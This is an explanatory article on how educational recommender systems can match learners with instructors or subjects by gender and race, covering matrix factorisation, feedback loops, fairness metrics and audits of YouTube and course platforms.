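# Fairness in educational recommender systems: matching learners with instructors or content by gender, race and other demographic attributes

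## What does it mean to match learners with instructors by gender or race?

An educational recommender system is software that selects or ranks videos, courses, tutors or study programmes for a particular learner. For example, it chooses the suggestions on a course platform's home page and orders the search results. A recommender matches learners by demographic attributes, such as gender, race, ethnicity, nationality or age, when it pairs them with instructors of their own group or steers different groups towards different subjects. Designers sometimes intend this matching, but it can also happen unintentionally.

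Software makes these choices because the catalogues are too large for learners to browse. Axios reported in May 2026 that Coursera and Udemy had merged (*Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant*). Coursera puts the combined total at more than 315,000 courses, 95,000 content creators and over 290 million learners. Learners see a short list instead. Researchers typically evaluate lists of one to twenty items, according to Rampisela's *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025), so the person or system choosing those items has considerable influence over who teaches whom.

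### What goes in and what comes out

A recommender works from records. *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones: a profile of the learner, which may include demographic attributes; descriptions of the items; and logs of what learners clicked, rated or completed. Some systems also record how topics in a subject relate, for instance that loops come after variables. Ratings are explicit feedback, because the learner states a preference. Clicks, enrolments and watch time are implicit feedback, from which the software infers a preference. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, because most people don't bother to rate things.

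The system uses these records to compute a score for each pair of learner and item. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes this as y = f(u, v), where u is the learner, v is the item (here, a course) and y is the predicted strength of the learner's interest. The system then ranks the courses by score and displays the top ones. Recommenders differ mostly in how they compute f, and much of the field uses one of two methods.

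Content-based filtering recommends items based on their descriptions. Askarbekuly and Luković (2024), in *Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems*, give the example of a student who shows interest in an activity tagged "Mathematics" and then receives more activities with that tag. The method needs good tags, which cost money to produce, and it tends to give people more of what they already had.

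Collaborative filtering bases its suggestions on the behaviour of other learners and needs no information about what a course contains or who teaches it. If two students have done well on many of the same activities and one of them then does well on a new activity, the system suggests it to the other. A variant compares activities instead of learners. If the same students rated activities A, B and C highly, the system suggests B and C to a newcomer who likes A. Collaborative filtering works poorly for new learners and new courses because they have no history. Engineers call this the cold-start problem and often combine several methods to get round it.

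Such systems also run outside the large platforms for MOOCs (massive open online courses, which anyone may join). Even for MOOCs, *Recommender Systems for MOOCs*, a survey of work published between 2012 and July 2019, found research on recommending discussion threads, fellow students, learning materials, and providers or teachers, as well as courses. Video sites rank lectures along with their other videos, and tutoring services rank the tutors themselves. Universities have begun to try course advisers built on language models, the technology behind chatbots; *From Interests to Insights* (2024) describes one. LinkedIn's *Develop skills that matter faster and more effectively with AI-powered coaching* advertises a chatbot that finds a course on request, and a student can also ask a general-purpose chatbot where to apply and what to study. A general-purpose chatbot may have no log of clicks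 and rely only on what the student types and what the model learned from its training text.

### What the ranking rewards

Educational recommenders usually favour whatever people choose, watch or finish, rather than whatever teaches best. Adobe (2023) states that the ranking in the staff-training software it sells to companies reflects how likely a learner is to enrol in a course and complete it. Udemy, in a reply on its own forum, names relevance to the search words and the number and quality of reviews among the factors in its search ranking. YouTube names relevance, engagement and quality. At the tutoring service Tutorful, the key factor is the tutor's engagement with the platform, which includes how well the tutor's relationships with students go. PMT Education's *How are the search results sorted?* lists reviews, experience and qualifications, hourly rate and response time. Some of these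 factors may well go along with good teaching, but none of them is a test of what a student can do afterwards.

Researchers have mostly made the same choice. Askarbekuly and Luković examined 28 papers on educational recommenders and found that fewer than half tried to optimise anything to do with learning, and only a third measured the effect of the recommendations by assessing what learners had achieved. In *Personalization in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, Rüdian (2026) reviewed a wider set of 234 conference papers on fitting teaching to the individual learner and found that 60 measured learning outcomes. One exception is *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems* (2026), which maximises the learner's gain in skill. But watch time is the standard measure for video. Bulathwela, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) argue for it in *Predicting Engagement in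 Video Lectures* on the grounds that people can't learn from a lecture they have stopped watching, and cite evidence that more engaged learners tend to have better outcomes.

Higher engagement can accompany less learning. In a two-week trial in an app that teaches beginners the Muslim prayer, Askarbekuly and colleagues randomly assigned more than 5,700 learners to a fixed sequence written by the app's staff, collaborative filtering, or a system that used a map of which lessons serve which learning goals. Collaborative filtering had the most sessions per learner (6.16, against 5.63 for the fixed sequence) but the lowest mastery score (0.39, against 0.46). Click rates on recommendations barely differed.

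This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not establish that the differences in mastery were statistically significant. They also scored a goal as zero if the learner never attempted a quiz on it, which may favour a fixed path through the whole syllabus. Still, the trial illustrates a possibility relevant to matching by gender. If women enrol more readily in courses taught by women, a system that maximises enrolment may show them such courses whether or not they learn more there.

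### Four ways to fill the list

Take a woman looking for an introductory programming course on a large platform. Her list might come about in any of four ways.

In *explicit matching*, the designer writes a rule that uses demographic attributes to match learners with instructors. For example, if a learner's profile says she is a woman, the rule can use the instructors' genders in the course records to move courses taught by women to the top of her list. Whoever chose the rule can be asked to defend it, and an engineer who wants to remove it knows where to look.

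In *requested matching*, the learner sets a filter for women instructors herself. Rüdian distinguishes personalisation, where the system decides on the change, from customisation, where the user asks for it. A filter is customisation. She can have her own reasons for using it, keep them private, and switch it off when she likes. The platform still had to record the instructors' genders and decide to offer the filter, but it made no assumption about what she, as a woman, would want.

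In *learned matching*, the system ranks women instructors first because, in past data, learners with histories like the learner's own tended to pick them, not because of a rule or a request. The list on her screen may be identical to the one that explicit matching would have produced, so she can't tell which kind of matching produced it, and quite possibly the company can't either.

*Mixed exposure* means that every learner, whatever their group, sees a varied set of instructors and subjects. The woman and the man who run the same search both get lists that include women and men. A platform that wants variety on every list has to build it in, because chance won't reliably produce it. If women teach one in ten of the programming courses and the ranking has no connection with gender, a list of ten would include no women about 35% of the time. This would happen more often if reviewers preferred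 men.

Real systems don't always fit neatly into one of the four. According to Adobe's *AI-based recommendation*, an account administrator can choose which learner attributes the software uses to form peer groups, and the activity of those peers then influences the recommendations. An administrator would presumably choose something like job role. But suppose a company recorded gender and the administrator chose that. No rule would mention instructors, so the matching would not be fully explicit, but a person would still have decided that women's recommendations should follow what other women did. The grouping therefore seems best described as explicit, and any resulting preference for women instructors as learned.

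### Instructors, subjects and levels

A recommender can match learners by gender to subjects as well as to instructors, for example by suggesting nursing to women and engineering to men. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small, openly available language models to suggest master's programmes for 360 invented students. The models tended to suggest engineering and computer science to the men, and social sciences and development studies to the women. In the basic version of the request, the student gave a gender, a nationality and a financial background but no field of interest, so the models had little besides gender to go on. The test is therefore good at exposing a model's default assumptions, but less useful for predicting what it would recommend to a student who says she wants to learn programming.

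A system can also match learners to a difficulty level by gender or race, so that when two people ask for the same subject, one gets an easier course. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, includes a test in which the model plays a teacher, and compares the average difficulty it picks for learners of different genders and ethnicities. Such differences do not always follow stereotypes. *From Interests to Insights* (2024) varied the stated sex in requests to its university course adviser. The adviser recommended a highly technical mathematics course more often for women and a more conceptual course on artificial intelligence more often for men, though the top three suggestions were the same for everyone.

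Matching learners with instructors is worth distinguishing from matching them with subjects or levels, because the arguments for the first don't apply to the second. A woman instructor may help a woman learn programming or stay with it, which can be tested by comparing students who had such an instructor with students who did not. Showing women fewer programming courses has no comparable benefit. The objections also differ. Matching with instructors separates people who are studying the same thing, whereas matching with subjects or levels limits what a person can study and therefore what work she can do later.

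Matching learners with instructors by gender can also change which subjects they are shown. Suppose women teach 10% of a platform's programming courses and 80% of its nursing courses. In a search for programming, a rule that favours women instructors for women learners changes only the order of the results. On the home page, where all subjects compete for space, the same rule fills women's recommendations with nursing courses. Even if the designer meant to bring women into computing, the rule would steer them away from it. It therefore matters whether a matching rule operates within a subject or across the whole catalogue.

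### Fair to whom?

Recommendations affect both learners and instructors, and fairness to one group does not guarantee fairness to the other. *Learner-side fairness* concerns the people who receive recommendations. The most common definition, according to Rampisela, is that recommendations should work about equally well for different users or groups of users. *Instructor-side fairness* concerns the people whose courses the system recommends or passes over. It depends on exposure, the share of attention an item or instructor can expect given how often and how high the system ranks it. Jin and colleagues cite a case from MOOCs in which American teachers gave more than 40% of the courses, while the system rarely recommended courses from the other 73 countries. Learners might have been content with those recommendations even though teachers in the other countries had good reason not to be.

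Recommender systems in schools involve additional parties. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) discusses a recommender for secondary school pupils in which teachers supply the material, parents may want to check what their children are using, and school management sets rules the system must follow.

Under strict matching, the size of an instructor's audience depends on how many learners and how many other instructors share her group, and hardly at all on her teaching. For example, a platform might have 1,000 people looking for a programming course, 200 of them women, and ten equally good courses, three of them taught by women. Spreading learners evenly would give each course 100. Matching everyone by gender would give the three women about 67 learners each and the seven men about 114 each, so the women would lose a third of their students under a rule that sounds favourable to women.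 If only one of the ten instructors were a woman, she would get all 200 women, and each of the nine men would get about 89 learners.

Checking that recommendations are balanced for both learners and instructors can still miss segregation by gender. If a platform recommends only courses by women to 100 women and only courses by men to 100 men, with equal numbers of courses of equal quality for each group, every learner receives equally good recommendations and every instructor gets the same exposure, but the platform has completely separated its users by gender. Rampisela makes the related point that a system may serve all groups of users equally well and still recommend different groups of items to each, which some would call unfair because it can perpetuate stereotypes.

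People disagree about whether platforms should match learners with instructors by gender or race, and not only about how to measure the effects. Supporters argue that role models from their own group may draw people into fields where they are underrepresented, and that a woman who finds only men teaching programming has already received a message about who belongs there. Opponents reply that matching also sorts people by group, and that a platform should not decide what a learner sees based on her gender or race.

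## How does a recommender come to match people when nobody told it to?

A platform can match learners with instructors by gender without recording anyone's gender. It needs only a log in which women and men click slightly differently, and a method that finds patterns in the log. Matrix factorisation, a standard form of collaborative filtering, is one such method, and a small numerical example can show how it works.

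### Scoring a learner against a course

Imagine a table with a row for each learner, a column for each course, and a rating or click in each cell where the learner has tried the course. Most cells are empty, and matrix factorisation predicts what belongs in them. It gives each learner a vector, which is a short list of numbers, and gives each course a vector of the same length. It then multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The sum is called the dot product. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, write the predicted score of learner i for course j as

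r_ij ≈ p_i · q_j + u_i + v_j

where p_i is the learner's vector and q_j is the course's. The single number u_i allows for learners who rate everything highly, and v_j for courses that almost everyone likes.

Training sets these numbers without an engineer choosing them. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the predicted scores with the recorded ones, and adjusts the vectors to reduce the average squared error. A penalty on large numbers makes the model less likely to memorise the data. After enough adjustments, learners with similar histories have similar vectors, and so do courses with similar audiences.

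Suppose each vector has two numbers, and we leave out u and v. Maria's vector is (0.9, 0.4) and Tom's is (0.9, −0.4). A woman teaches a programming course with the vector (0.8, 0.3), and a man teaches one with the vector (0.8, −0.3). Maria's score for the woman's course is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.84, and her score for the man's is 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.60. Tom's scores are the reverse. The first number acts as an interest in programming, which is the same for Maria and Tom, so the second number determines whose course each of them sees first.

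That second number can track gender even though gender was never an input. If women click the first course and others like it a little more often than men do, the model can reduce its error by giving those courses and most women a positive second number, and most men a negative one. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates the method with a simplified map of films that has two hypothetical dimensions, one running from female-oriented to male-oriented and the other from serious to escapist.

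Real vectors can have hundreds of numbers, and gender need not be stored in just one of them. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so nothing in the training aligns gender with a particular position. Gender is more likely to be a direction that combines many of the numbers, so an engineer may well find no single gender column to delete.

A course's vector describes its audience, not its instructor, so a recommender learns to match learners with instructors by gender only if the two genders are correlated in the data. Coursera's *Applying Data Science to Build Inclusive Products* (2019) reports that when a course had a woman instructor, the share of women among those enrolling was about nine percentage points higher in the raw data. Coursera noted that women might simply teach in fields that already attract women. That would matter to someone deciding whom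 to hire, but a recommender that relies on correlations will use the pattern whatever its cause. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the old story that beer and nappies sell well together because young fathers buy both. A system trained on those sales recommends beer to anyone who buys nappies.

### Why deleting the gender field fails

Deleting gender from the learner's profile cannot remedy this in basic matrix factorisation, because the only input is behaviour. Yao and Huang add that even in systems that do use profile fields, removing the sensitive ones is often not enough, because other fields are correlated with them.

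In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, Spotify researchers Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a model that the company used to pick candidate podcasts twice, once with the listener's gender as an input and once without. They sampled 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States and fitted a linear classifier to predict gender from each listener's vector. The classifier was right for 99.3% of held-out listeners when the model had been trained with gender and about 82% when it had not, compared with 50% for random guessing. The podcasts' vectors also clustered along the gender direction, though less sharply when the model was trained without gender.

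Other data give lower figures. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, trained three kinds of recommender on one set of film ratings and two sets of music listening, with no gender input. They gave an "attacker" program the vectors and genders of 80% of the users and used it to predict the gender of the rest. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for women and men, ranged from 0.62 to 0.75, where chance is 0.5. The same attack placed film viewers in the right one of three age bands about 60% of the time, but on one of the music sets it predicted age no better than chance. An attacker can sometimes work with fewer known cases. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, cite earlier work that inferred users' gender from their ratings using only a small set of people who had disclosed theirs.

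Recovering gender from a vector does not prove that gender affects the recommendations. Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025) examined the recommendations themselves in *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness*. Four common algorithms all suggested romance films more often to women and action films more often to men. Their accuracy was similar for both groups, so a check on accuracy alone would have missed this difference. Much of the difference presumably reflects what the viewers had watched, so it isn't all error.

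These measurements come from podcasts, films and music. Course histories might reveal more, because subject choice is strongly related to gender, or less, because a typical learner takes a handful of courses but plays thousands of songs.

### Names, faces and voices

A viewing history is a proxy, a recorded feature that reveals an unrecorded demographic attribute. A recommender can also get such attributes directly, when a learner fills in a profile field or states her gender in a request to a chatbot, as in the tests of the university course adviser in *From Interests to Insights*.

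First names can also lead a recommender to match people by gender. Coursera said in 2019 that it recorded the gender learners stated when they created a profile, and that it had also "invested in inferring gender" from a combination of first name, location and language. Location and language help because Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. Coursera's stated purpose was to measure and raise the number of women taking courses in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). It didn't say whether the inferred gender affected the ranking of courses, but once a company stores such a field among its core data, any of its teams could use it as an input.

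Instructors' names often appear in course descriptions, which many newer recommenders use a language model to turn into vectors. Removing the name first may not hide the instructor's identity well, judging by what Beková and Alves found with films. They had a language model rewrite plot summaries without titles or the names of actors and directors, turned the results into vectors, and tried to identify each film by comparing its vector with those of separately written descriptions. On a scale where 1 means the right film always came first and 0.5 means it came roughly second, the attack scored between 0.32 and 0.51 with 1,000 to 5,000 candidate films. Someone who could identify a course this way could then look up who teaches it.

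Lecture videos also contain the instructor's face. Mendes, Vieira and colleagues (2020), in *A Clustering-Based Method for Automatic Educational Video Recommendation*, built a recommender that uses faces and nothing else. It works as follows:

1. The software takes one frame per second from each video and finds the faces in it.
2. A neural network, trained beforehand on 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people, turns each face into a vector of 2,048 numbers.
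3. The software groups similar vectors within a video, so that ideally each group is one person, and averages each group.
4. It groups these averages across all the videos, to find where the same person appears again.
5. It ranks other videos by how much of the screen time they share. If a lecturer appears in 80% of the frames of one video and 50% of another, the pair scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. With several shared lecturers, the scores add up.

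This system links videos of the same lecturer. It does not store names or sort lecturers by gender or race. A video that shares no lecturer with the current one scores zero, however alike the lecturers look. Mendes and colleagues tested the system on 98 YouTube videos featuring 16 people, and it scored 99.165% on a measure that reaches 100% when every relevant video ranks above every irrelevant one.

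Suppose a designer replaced step 4 with a rule that recommends lecturers whose face vectors are close to the current lecturer's, perhaps to have something to suggest when a lecturer has made only one video. Two people of the same gender, age and skin colour tend to look more alike than two people picked at random, so a learner who watched a young Black woman would probably be recommended more young Black women, even without a gender or race field in the software. The existing version could do the same by mistake, because it is most likely to confuse lecturers who look alike. A test with 16 people gives little evidence of how often that would happen with thousands.

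Voices could have the same effect. Pitch and accent carry information about gender and nationality, so a system that turned soundtracks into vectors and recommended lectures with similar vectors would tend to group lecturers by both.

### How a one-point preference becomes complete sorting

The mechanism described so far explains how gender gets into the scores. Depending on what the platform does with those scores, a slight difference between them can produce lists that contain only women.

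Suppose women teach 30 of 100 equally good programming courses. When women see a course, they click it with probability 0.11 if a woman teaches it and 0.10 if a man does. The difference is small, and most women who click do so for reasons other than the instructor's gender. But a ranker that sorts by predicted click probability puts all 30 woman-taught courses at the top of every woman's list, so a screen that shows ten courses shows only courses taught by women.

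Now suppose the platform fills each place by a lottery in which a course's chance is proportional to its click probability. Woman-taught courses then get 30 × 0.11 = 3.3 shares and man-taught courses get 70 × 0.10 = 7.0, so women teach 3.3/10.3, or 32%, of the courses shown. The list has about three courses taught by women and seven taught by men, close to the make-up of the catalogue. The sorted list brings an average of 1.10 clicks and the lottery about 1.03, so the lottery loses only about one click in every fifteen lists.

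The platform also doesn't need to be confident about a learner's gender. Suppose men have the opposite preference, with click rates of 0.11 for man-taught courses and 0.10 for woman-taught ones, and let p be the probability that a learner is a woman, given the learner's history. The predicted click rate is then 0.10 + 0.01p for woman-taught courses and 0.11 − 0.01p for man-taught ones. The first is larger whenever p is above one half, so a probability of 51% produces the same ranking as a probability of 99%. If the system classifies 75% of women correctly, which is about the best that Feng and colleagues' attacker achieved, three quarters of women get ten woman-taught courses, and the rest get ten man-taught ones because their histories resemble men's.

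The example is extreme because real courses are not equally appealing. If click probabilities within each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, women would teach about half of the courses in the top tenth of a woman's ranking instead of all of them, which is still well above 30%. The platform also has to detect the preference. Telling a click probability of 0.11 from one of 0.10 with reasonable confidence takes about 7,500 displays of each kind of course, which a large platform collects quickly but a university department may never collect.

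### What one round of retraining does

Learners click on what a recommender shows them, and the recommender then trains on those clicks. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how this feedback loop lets even small distortions compound.

In the example, 1,000 women each first see ten courses picked at random. The platform trains on their clicks, sorts the courses, and shows each woman a new list of ten, breaking ties at random.

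| | Displays | Clicks | Clicks per course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lists, 30 woman-taught courses | 3,000 | 330 | 11 |
| Random lists, 70 man-taught courses | 7,000 | 700 | 10 |
| Sorted lists, 30 woman-taught courses | 10,000 | 1,100 | 37 |
| Sorted lists, 70 man-taught courses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both rounds together, woman-taught | 13,000 | 1,430 | 48 |
| Both rounds together, man-taught | 7,000 | 700 | 10 |

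After the first round, a course taught by a woman had 1.1 times as many clicks from women as one taught by a man. After the second round, it had 4.8 times as many, although the women's preferences had not changed. In a system that retrains on click counts, the training data would now look like strong evidence that women avoid courses taught by men.

The system's mistake is to treat a missing click as a sign of dislike. Xu and colleagues write the recorded feedback as Y = O × R, where O is 1 if the person saw the item and R is 1 if she would have liked it. A zero can mean that she disliked the item or that she never saw it. Dividing clicks by displays recovers the true rates of 0.11 and 0.10. That stops the estimated gap from growing, but the ranker still sorts completely on a gap of one percentage point. It also gathers no new data on how women respond to courses taught by men, so the platform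 won't find out if their preferences change. If the platform had filled the second round by lottery instead, the ratio of total clicks would have been about 1.15. A lottery therefore also drifts if the platform retrains on raw counts, but much more slowly.

### Feedback loops in music, films and shopping

Outside researchers can rarely observe a feedback loop on a real platform. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) uses a simulation for this reason and describes the usual procedure: train the recommender on real ratings, generate a list for each user, add some of the recommended items to the user's profile as if she had chosen them, and repeat.

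The best-known gender imbalance in this line of work concerns musicians. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) trained a form of matrix factorisation on listening records from the music site Last.fm. Women made up 25.44% of the artists it recommended, almost exactly their 25.26% share of what people had been playing. But the first woman on a list appeared at around eighth place on average, compared with about fourth on random lists, while the first man appeared between first and second. So the system preserved women's overall share but ranked them lower or concentrated them on some listeners' lists.

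Ferraro and colleagues then ran 20 rounds of retraining, assuming that every user played all ten recommended artists in each round. When they moved men down the ranking by a fixed number of places, women's share rose over the rounds, and the system needed less and less correction because the new listening data already contained more women. A feedback loop can reinforce a deliberate change as well as an accidental one. The assumption that users play everything on the list surely exaggerates how fast this happens.

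In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic simulation, in which people could ignore recommendations. They used Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, and gave each simulated person a fixed probability of choosing from the recommended list instead of independently. When the researchers held that probability fixed and followed the same people over time, the variety of what each person consumed fell under every recommender they tried. Yet at the end of the run, people who followed recommendations more often appeared to have more varied consumption. An audit based on a single snapshot could thus miss the narrowing, or even report the opposite.

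Recommendations can narrow without matching people to their own group. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), the simulated loop moved women, the minority in the data, significantly further from their initial preferences than it moved men, under every algorithm tested. Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, found that most of the models they simulated reduced the share of music by artists from the listener's own country, and that listeners in less represented countries, such as Finland, fared worst in the long run.

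These results are the opposite of the programming course example, where the loop steered women towards courses taught by women, so a feedback loop does not always produce matching. The difference probably depends on how well the vectors describe the smaller group. When there is plenty of data on women's choices, the model can learn a separate pattern for them and amplify it in its recommendations. When there are few women, their clicks contribute little to the total error, and the model may do nearly as well by treating them as men. On a programming platform with mostly male learners, it would then show women the male-taught courses that men prefer.

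It is uncertain how much of this carries over to education. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy for bias over repeated retraining or with live users. The domains it lists include films, music, shopping, news and app stores, but not education. Yao and Huang simulated course recommendation with 400 students and 300 courses, but they trained the model only once, so the simulation had no feedback loop. Women who enjoyed STEM were as likely to like a STEM course as men who did. In the skewed version, women who enjoyed STEM made up only a tenth of the students, and the chance that a student rated a course depended on the student's group and the type of course. Each of these skews made the prediction errors more unequal between women and men, and the combination was worst, even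 though the simulated students always rated honestly. The simulation dealt with course subjects. In *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences* (2017), Yao and Huang named instructors' demographics as another possible source of unfairness and left it to future work.

Course platforms share the basic mechanism, since they rank by predicted behaviour and can train on the resulting clicks. The loop should run more slowly there, because people choose courses far less often than songs, and many arrive with a particular course or qualification in mind, so they may follow recommendations less. But the model learns from everyone's clicks together, so a platform with millions of learners can pick up a group pattern even if each of them takes only two courses a year. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size could be anything from negligible to large. A platform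 could measure it by showing a small random share of learners an unsorted list and comparing their choices with everyone else's.

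## What have audits of educational search and recommendation found?

An audit compares what a recommender shows with what a fair one would show. Outsiders can often do this without seeing the code or training data, because they only need the recommender's lists. But they have to decide what a fair list would look like, and researchers use several definitions, so the same system can count as fair under one but not another.

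### Measures of fairness

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men use a platform, and it shows an introductory programming course to 200 of the women and 400 of the men. *Demographic parity* requires both groups to have the same chance of seeing the course:

P(shown | woman) = P(shown | man)

The vertical bar means "given that the learner is". The two chances here are 0.2 and 0.4, so the platform fails.

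Now suppose that 250 of the women and 500 of the men would like to learn programming, and that everyone who saw the course was one of these people. *Equal opportunity* requires the same chance only among learners for whom the course is relevant:

P(shown | woman, interested) = P(shown | man, interested)

Both chances are now 0.8 (200 out of 250 and 400 out of 500), so the platform passes. People who think a platform should respect the interests learners arrive with will tend to prefer equal opportunity. But these interests may partly reflect what women and men have been shown before, in which case a platform can satisfy equal opportunity and still preserve the old gap. Auditors also rarely know who is interested and usually have to guess from clicks, which depend on the platform's earlier lists.

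*Counterfactual fairness* applies to one learner at a time. As Rampisela describes it, a person should get the same outcome if her group membership were different. If x is everything else about the learner and f is the list she receives, then

f(x, woman) = f(x, man)

It is easy to test roughly whether a chatbot's recommendations depend on a learner's gender by changing one word of the request. This is much harder on a platform that ranks by viewing history, because a learner's gender may have influenced which videos they watched. An auditor who changes only the gender field will miss any information about gender that the system picks up from the history.

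These three measures can all describe fairness to learners. For instructors, auditors often measure *exposure*, which gives more weight to places near the top of the list. Gezici and Saygin (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Educational Videos*, weight place i by 1/log(i + 1). With logarithms to base 2, first place counts 1, third place 0.5 and seventh place 0.33. A group's share of exposure is then

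(sum of the weights of the group's places) / (sum of the weights of all places)

If six men fill the top half of a list of twelve and six women fill the bottom half, the men get 65% of the exposure, although each group has half the places.

Scores on such measures can be hard to interpret. Rampisela cites two measures that both run from 0 (fairest) to 1. When researchers applied them to the same set of systems, the scores were between 0 and 0.04 on one measure and between 0.6 and 1 on the other, so a company could truthfully report either result.

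### The excess match rate

None of these measures says directly whether a recommender pairs learners with instructors of their own group. A simple measure that does is the *excess match rate*:

excess match rate = s − b

Here s is the share of a learner's list taught by instructors of the learner's own group, and b is the share expected if the system picked from the relevant courses regardless of instructors' group. If women teach five of the ten programming courses on a woman's list and 30% of the relevant courses, the excess is s − b = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

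A single list is weak evidence, so audits need to average over many learners. If each of the ten places on a list had an independent 30% chance of going to a woman, about 15% of lists would contain five or more women.

The bigger difficulty is choosing b, the baseline. With made-up but plausible figures, the same list of five women and five men gives these results:

| Baseline | Women's share | Excess match rate |
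|---|---|---|
| All programming courses, including unsuitable ones | 20% | +0.30 |
| Programming courses relevant to this learner | 30% | +0.20 |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 50% | 0 |
| Courses this learner took before | 60% | −0.10 |

An auditor could therefore report strong matching, no matching or the reverse of matching from the same list, depending on the baseline. A baseline of equal numbers makes sense if the aim is equal representation, and the learner's own history makes sense if the worry is that the system exaggerates her habits. For detecting matching, relevant courses seem the best baseline, but only if the auditor defines relevance by something like subject, level and language. If relevance means "courses the system predicts she will click", the baseline already includes any preference for women instructors that the system has learned, so the measured excess of women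 instructors shrinks towards zero.

Looking at men's lists as well solves part of this problem. Suppose men who run the same search also get five women and five men. Their same-group share is 0.50 and their baseline is 0.70, so their excess is −0.20. In that case the platform is promoting women instructors to everyone, which may be good or bad, rather than matching learners with instructors by gender. If it were matching, men's lists would contain more men than women's lists do.

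Let w be the share of courses taught by women in women's lists, m the same share in men's lists, and b the baseline share. The excess of courses taught by someone of the learner's own gender is w − b in women's lists and (1 − m) − (1 − b), or b − m, in men's lists. These add up to w − m, which doesn't depend on the baseline. An auditor can therefore detect matching by comparing two groups of learners looking for the same thing, without settling what the right proportion of women would be. Not all of the audits below make this comparison.

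### Who appears in educational videos

Gezici and Saygin examined YouTube's search results for ten university subjects. They took ten course modules for each subject from a British advice site for university applicants, searched YouTube for each module's name, and kept the first twelve videos. This gave 100 searches and 1,200 results. They searched from a British internet address in a private browsing window to keep viewing history from affecting the ranking. They then labelled each relevant video by whether its narrators seemed to be mostly men or mostly women, leaving out videos with no clear majority or no narrator.

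Their main score is the men's share minus the women's share. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if men narrate everything. The average was 0.56 for the STEM subjects and 0.33 for the others, which means that men narrated about 78% and 66% of the labelled videos. Both figures differ significantly from an even split, and from each other. Converting the scores for individual subjects in the same way gives:

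| STEM subject | Men's share | Other subject | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 85% | English language and literature | 89% |
| Mathematics | 84% | Politics | 69% |
| Computer science | 80% | Psychology | 68% |
| Chemistry | 78% | Sociology | 59% |
| Biology | 60% | Public relations | 48% |

English was the most male subject, which is hard to explain by science stereotypes alone. With ten searches per subject, the order could easily change if the audit were repeated.

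Men were not clearly concentrated at the top of the results. The STEM score was 0.62 for the first three videos and 0.56 for all twelve, and the difference was not significant. Gezici and Saygin also averaged the size of the skew in each search, ignoring its direction. In STEM, this measure was significantly higher for exposure in the first three places than in all twelve. That is weak evidence about the ranking, because three videos can't divide evenly between women and men, so a short list tends to score higher even if YouTube is neutral.

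Gezici and Saygin state that a narrator's gender should not affect the results, and they treat any departure from equal numbers of male and female narrators as bias. Their audit shows what a British student without a viewing history would have seen, but it can't establish that YouTube's software favours men, since men may have made most of the suitable videos. Gezici and Saygin do not determine the source of the skew.

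In a study of Spain, *The Gender Gap Among EduTubers and the Factors Significantly Influencing It*, Pattier (2021) collected 204 educational YouTube channels run by individuals, each with at least 1,000 subscribers and 300,000 views. Men ran 76% of the channels, although women make up 66.6% of Spain's teachers. Men's share was 90% in educational technology (a category with only about ten channels), 83% in mathematics, 81% in the sciences, 64% in art and culture and 61% in the humanities.

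If a recommender picked at random from these channels, women would run 24% of the channels it suggested. That is 26 percentage points below an even split and about 43 points below women's share of the teaching profession, but it equals their share of the available channels. An engineer at YouTube might reasonably use the available channels as the baseline, but this may hide some of the skew that an audit is meant to detect. Pattier selected the channels by their subscribers and views, and YouTube's own recommendations presumably helped to produce both.

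An audit's result also depends on whether its baseline counts channels or videos. Pattier found that 71% of the men's channels had more than 100 videos, compared with 45% of the women's. A system that picks videos at random would therefore probably show even fewer women than one that picks channels at random, though neither is coded to prefer men.

Neither of these studies measures matching. Gezici and Saygin removed personalisation, so in effect every learner got the same list and w − m was zero by design. They leave comparing women's and men's results to future work.

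### What course recommenders do with popularity

Researchers usually study personalised course lists by running standard algorithms on old ratings. A common source is COCO, a public collection of ratings from a large online course marketplace. *Connecting User and Item Perspectives in Popularity Debiasing for Collaborative Recommendation* (2020) uses a subset with 617,588 ratings of 30,399 courses by 37,040 learners, each of whom rated at least ten courses. It tests two common families of ranking algorithm and finds both biased by popularity on two measures, which apply demographic parity and equal opportunity to courses instead of learners.

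The strength of the bias depends heavily on the algorithm. The average course in this data has 20 ratings. A recommender that offers everyone the best sellers suggests courses with about 1,500 ratings each. One personalised method, a form of matrix factorisation designed for implicit feedback, suggests courses with about 400, while a method built to balance accuracy with diversity suggests courses with only 11. The share of the catalogue recommended to at least one learner also varies, from about 1% to nearly half. This share can't be judged from accuracy scores, since the algorithm that best predicts learners' ratings in this data recommends only 4% of the courses.

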